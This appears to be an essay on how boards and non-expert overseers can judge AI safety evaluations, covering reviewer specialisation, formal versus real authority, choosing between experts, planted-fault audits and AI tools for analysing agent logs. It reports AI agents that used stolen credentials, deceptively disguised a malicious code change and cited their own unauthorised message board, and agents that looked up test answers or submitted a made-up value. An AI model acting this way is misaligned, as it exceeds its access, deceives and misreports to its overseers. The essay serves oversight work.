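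Specialisation can make up for the lack of a second reviewer. An expert in biological weapons who reports 72% of the faults in her field does as well alone as two generalists who each report 47.5%. Dividing the work by topic therefore makes sense when the topics need very different skills. The company should then describe the result as one review of each topic, because four clean reports on four topics do not confirm one another.

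Dividing topics among reviewers can also leave gaps. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Nobody outside the company will examine the missing parts unless another evaluator takes them on.

Reviewers' work may overlap by accident. Apollo and METR, for example, may be examining the same large training run, judging by Mark Chen's description of Apollo's access. If so, OpenAI could ask both to look for the same kinds of misbehaviour in a shared sample of transcripts and report their findings separately. The overlap between their lists would give a first estimate of how much both had missed in that sample, but not in the models and records that neither is allowed to see.

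A company could plan for its reviewers' work to overlap at moderate cost. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. AI evaluators could similarly re-examine a random fifth of one another's material without seeing the original findings. If they often found serious faults that the first evaluator had missed, the company would know that the other four-fifths needed a second look.

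## Oversight by people who cannot judge the technical work

When two reviewers disagree about an AI model, the people who must choose between them often can't follow either argument. A machine-learning professor chairs OpenAI's safety committee, but its members have also included a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. Few of the legislators who voted for Illinois's audit law could test a model themselves, and neither could most judges or most of the public. *Expertise and public policy*, a guide by Thomas and Buckmaster on the Australian Parliament's website, describes policy makers as increasingly dependent on experts at a time when people question experts more than ever.

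### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A board that can forbid a release has formal authority over it, but the development team has real authority if the board approves whatever the team recommends because no director knows enough to choose differently.

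In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. If the superior learns what each project would bring, she picks the one she prefers. If she learns nothing, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because a project she picked blindly could turn out much worse. Approving it is sensible as long as their interests overlap enough.

Suppose a board understands 10 out of 100 decisions well enough to make them itself. The team understands 81 of the other 90 and proposes its favourite option for each. The board approves all 81 proposals and takes no action on the remaining nine decisions. If an informed board would favour the same option as the team 70% of the time, it would have chosen a different option in about 24 of the 81 cases.

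The team in this example also has a reason to keep the board ignorant, because it gets its favourite option 90% of the time when the board doesn't understand the decision and 70% when it does. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from a superior's will share less information if the superior can overrule him. Giving a board more power can therefore reduce what it is told, unless the board also gains its own sources of information.

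Superiors lose real authority when they have too many subordinates or too little time. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who get involved only when they receive the documents usually have to approve the annual report. In their model, the superior also checks less when the product will soon be obsolete, because each day of delay uses up a larger share of its useful life. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a board that waits for the final test results may have only days to question those results.

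Closer checking also has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good options. This drawback doesn't arise when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. A board can therefore be strict about whether staff ran a required test, but if it second-guesses how an engineer looks for unknown dangers, she may search less hard.

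If one of the options would seriously harm an uninformed superior, she can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't that option. A board could likewise refuse to release an AI model without a convincing safety case. But in the superior-subordinate model, this works only if the superior can easily verify the proof. A director who can't tell a good safety case from a bad one has to decide whom to trust to judge it.

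### When an overseer receives everything

A company can give an overseer every document and leave them no better informed. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the agents' transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one novel a day. The investigators' AI tools condensed this to well over a thousand pages of analysis. A director who read 30 pages an hour for 20 hours would get through only 600 of them.

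Suppose a board receives a 1,000-page file, and a single page shows that an agent switched off a monitor. A director who reads 100 pages at random has a 10% chance of seeing that page. If she has a 50% chance of recognising what it means when she sees it, her overall chance of detecting the problem is 5%. If the estimated risk of a serious fault was 20% before her review, finding nothing lowers that estimate only to 19.2%, even though the company hid nothing.

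A summary solves the problem of length, but its writer gains real authority over the decision, so the development team shouldn't write it. The directors can keep some control by setting the questions it must answer, such as which tests the model failed, who objected to the release, and what has changed since the last version. If each answer cites a page in the file, an outside expert can check a random selection of the answers against it.

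### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. All five are harder to use in AI because most people who know the leading models well have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to.

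Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice can't check it and *exoteric* if she can. "The model's internal activity shows no sign of deception" is esoteric, while "the evaluators had the model for four days" is exoteric. Experts' arguments rest largely on esoteric statements, so a novice has to judge the arguments indirectly. For example, if one expert answers every objection and another answers none, the first probably knows more.

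This is weak evidence, because some people are better at debating, and lawyers coach their expert witnesses. Recognising whether a reply answers the objection also takes some knowledge. In AI, unequal access adds another problem, since an outside critic may have no answer only because the company won't show her the logs. When Apollo and OpenAI argued in public about access that December, neither gave enough detail for a listener to check who was right.

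Agreement from other experts helps only if they did some checking of their own. Suppose a director thinks a model has a 50% chance of being safe. She asks an expert who calls 80% of safe models safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones. If he says this model is safe, the chance that it is safe rises to 73%. If a second expert with the same record investigates separately and agrees, the chance rises to 88%. If the second expert only repeats what the first said, it stays at 73%. Goldman shows that it also stays there if the second expert might have disagreed, as long as she was no more likely to agree with the first if he was right than if he was wrong.

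In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Without settling this dispute, a director can still act sensibly by asking the second expert what she checked. An expert who read the first expert's reasoning and tried hard to refute it adds something even if she ran no tests.

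Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because people earn them by mastering the methods and accepting the facts that established experts consider fundamental. American courts have relied on a similar idea: from 1923 to 1993, the main test for scientific testimony was whether its basis had "gained general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court then told judges to consider several criteria, including general acceptance and peer review. Both tests rely at least partly on a field's judgment of its own members. In AI, a job at a leading developer is one of the most impressive credentials, so approval from the field may partly be approval from the industry.

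Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices', or even than chance. If he is right, a credential is good evidence that someone can run a hacking test, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate the risk of something that has never happened.

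Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the companies may have funded studies of better drugs. In AI, both experts will often have something at stake, such as shares, access to the next model or a donor's approval. A novice can still ask which conclusion each expert's interests favour. If an evaluator reports a serious fault even though she hopes to be invited back, her interests can't easily explain the finding.

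A whole field can also be biased. Goldman warns that researchers who compete for money may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is. Safety researchers could exaggerate the evidence for dangers, and company scientists the evidence that safeguards work. A statistician or a security engineer from outside AI may notice the exaggeration sooner than another AI expert.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because non-experts can sometimes check later a statement that they cannot check now. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Directors often have little other evidence. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) includes a model in which a boss must approve or veto the next project knowing only how earlier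 ones turned out.

Few AI experts have a long record of clear predictions. The attack on Hugging Face fitted METR's earlier warning about rogue deployments, but one success could be luck. Reassuring predictions are even harder to judge. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, someone who predicts every year that none will happen has an 82% chance of being right ten years in a row.

### Predictions, planted faults and paid critics

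A board or a regulator can build up experts' track records deliberately, by asking them to write down predictions before a release and scoring the predictions afterwards. Suppose a company's head of safety and an outside evaluator each estimate the probability of ten events in the next six months, such as someone publishing a way round the model's safeguards. The head of safety gives each event a 10% chance, and the evaluator gives each 40%.

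A common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results, so lower scores are better. If four of the events happen, the head of safety scores 0.33 and the evaluator 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the evaluator. If just one event happens, the head of safety scores 0.09 and the evaluator 0.18.

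The directors need no technical knowledge to do this calculation, but ten predictions are too few to show who is the better forecaster. The predictions also have to be about events that the company can't conceal. Someone who predicts small incidents well may be poor at predicting catastrophes, which happen too rarely for those predictions to be scored.

A regulator could measure working auditors' detection rates directly by giving them models with planted faults. Researchers already build such models for experiments. Suppose an outside group prepares 20 copies of a model, each with a different serious fault, and mixes in fault-free copies to count false alarms. If an auditor finds 14 of the 20 faults, her measured detection rate, d, is 0.7.

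Her true rate could be quite different, because 20 faults are a small sample. Finding 14 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. The table shows how this range narrows with more planted faults, and what it means for a clean report if the starting risk is 20% and the auditor reports everything she finds.

| Faults planted | Faults found | Plausible range for d | Chance of a serious fault after a clean report |
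|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% | 1.7% to 14.0% |
| 20 | 14 | 46% to 88% | 2.9% to 11.9% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% | 5.0% to 9.1% |

Small samples cause the same problem in real investigations. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents from the Hugging Face incident and found that nine had at some point taken on work that came directly or through other agents from a single organising agent. By the same calculation, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

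Even a test with 100 planted faults measures only how well an auditor finds the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant. The company shouldn't choose the faults, since it could pick easy ones. An auditor who knows she is being tested may also work harder than usual, so the models with planted faults should be mixed in with her ordinary work.

An opposing expert lets non-experts hear more than the company's side. Suppose a safety case rests on three claims: the model can't escape its sandbox, monitors would notice an attempt, and staff would respond within an hour. The board pays a critic a flat fee to attack the case and gives her access to the evidence. She can't refute the first two claims, but she finds that nobody answered the alerts on three of the last ten weekends. The directors can see that this disproves the third claim, even if they don't understand sandboxes.

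Much of a critic's value comes from turning a technical dispute into questions that outsiders can judge. But she will nearly always find something to object to, and the directors may not be able to tell a fatal objection from a trivial one. They could ask the company to answer each objection in writing and have a neutral referee sort the disputed ones. Written exchanges also reduce the advantage of a polished speaker. If the critic hopes to work for the company one day, she may hold back her best objection without the directors knowing.

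### Promises and records that anyone can check

Companies can also make promises that outsiders can check with a yes-or-no question. A reader who knows no biology can see that SecureBio had four business days with Astra, fewer than the 20 that are often needed according to the evaluators' standard.

Altman's undefined promise of "employee-like access" was much harder to test, because critics of the November agreements couldn't point to a specific term that OpenAI had broken. According to Mother Jones, METR had described the ideal more precisely in October, as access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". METR's examples were training code and the company's simulation tools. An outsider could turn that into questions such as "Could the evaluators read the training code?"

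A yes-or-no test of whether a company kept a promise can't show whether the promise was worth making. A company could give evaluators 20 days with an outdated version of the model and pass. Someone outside the company should therefore help choose the promises.

Incident records let non-experts look for patterns over time. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, including how training and deployment led to them. Ideally, independent researchers would do these investigations or at least review them.

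Incident totals can mislead. Suppose a company logs 10 incidents one year and 40 the next. If it monitored a quarter of its agents' work in the first year and all of it in the second, and the amount of work stayed the same, the agents probably behaved no worse. The log should therefore show how much work the company monitored. Totals will also mislead if the company punishes managers for high ones, because managers will then report low totals however the agents behave.

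Objections that executives overruled show who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates stop making proposals they expect to be rejected. Suppose safety staff objected to 12 releases last year and executives overruled them nine times. This year they objected twice, and executives accepted both objections. The share of objections that succeeded rose from 25% to 100%. This could mean that executives have become more receptive, but if the number of serious incidents stayed the same, staff may have just stopped raising objections. An anonymous survey could help show which explanation is right.

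The same count applies to the board. If it has approved 40 releases out of 40, either the executives bring only releases they know it would accept, or it approves whatever they bring. A director can find out which by asking for examples of releases that the executives changed or dropped because they expected the board to object.

### AI tools that read the evidence

Overseers can use AI tools to analyse more text than people can read. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes how a Princeton team used one to analyse 2,184 records of agents at work. The team discovered that one agent had found the answer to a test question on the web, and that another had submitted a made-up value after failing to open a file. A person can confirm findings like these by reading the relevant part of the log.

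The records of the attack on Hugging Face were much harder to analyse, because hundreds of agents had worked together for days. Investigators from METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed other agents. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the resulting reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One tool reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but had to rely heavily on the tools' assessments.

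One case shows how such a tool can mislead a reader. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look innocent. The first tool's account didn't make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second tool, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the agents' own unauthorised message board. Albergotti argued that approval from others involved in the wrongdoing didn't excuse it.

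Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. He wrote that the investigators missed parts of the story that they now consider essential until almost the end, when they received a much fuller set of transcripts. The agents under investigation were not easy to understand, even with tools that were about as capable as the agents. He thinks the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than the help that better AI provides.

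Wijk and colleagues still considered the tools worth using, and say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible. They believed that a reasonable person would have avoided most of the errors with enough time, which they did not have. Better instructions improved the results somewhat.

Non-experts are more exposed to these errors than the investigators were, because they are less able to notice that a summary sounds wrong. They can test a tool the same way an auditor would. Suppose people have already found deception in ten transcripts, and the tool detects it in eight of them. Its true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so a board should ask for a larger test before relying on it. The board should also require the tool to quote the evidence for each important claim, so that someone can check it.

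Overseers become more dependent on a company when it also supplies the tool they use. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its model, which they valued at about $400,000, and unusually high limits on how fast they could use it. That amount is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance. A small nonprofit couldn't easily pay this much, and a company that disliked the nonprofit's questions could offer less next time. The company may also be able to see what the investigators ask its model and learn what they suspect before they publish.

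The tool may also share faults with the models under review, such as a tendency to excuse a certain kind of cheating. A government or a shared fund could pay for computing power and let overseers choose a tool from another developer. However, models from different developers may still share some weaknesses.

### What non-experts can decide

Non-experts are well placed to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Suppose experts agree that a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, which makes the expected damage $100 million. The company expects to earn $150 million from the release and would pay only $1 billion of that damage, so its expected loss is $10 million. Other people bear the remaining $90 million and may get little in return. An engineer who understands the model perfectly has no special standing to decide whether that is fair. Legislators can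 set limits on such risks or make the company pay for more of the damage.

Technical settings can conceal decisions of this kind. Suppose a monitor at its strictest setting catches 95% of the agents' attempts to break rules and raises 1,000 false alarms a day, while a looser setting catches 80% and raises 50. Engineers should measure these figures, but choosing between the settings means deciding how much danger to accept to save staff time. If nobody brings the choice to the board, the engineers will make it themselves, perhaps without noticing that it isn't purely technical.

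Non-experts should leave it to experts to judge whether a test measures what its designers claim, how likely an accident is, and whether a repair works. A director who overrides a well-supported estimate on a hunch will probably make the decision worse. She can still insist on a second opinion, choose experts the development team didn't suggest, and ask them what evidence would change their minds.

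The experts may still disagree. If one puts the chance of the $10 billion accident at 0.1% and another at 5%, the expected damage is between $10 million and $500 million. The directors can't work out who is right, but they can decide which mistake they would rather make. They could adopt a rule that the company acts on the higher estimate until further tests narrow the gap, and postpones the release if the evidence arrives late. They should adopt it months before a launch, because a board that first discusses the question the night before will probably approve whatever the team proposes.
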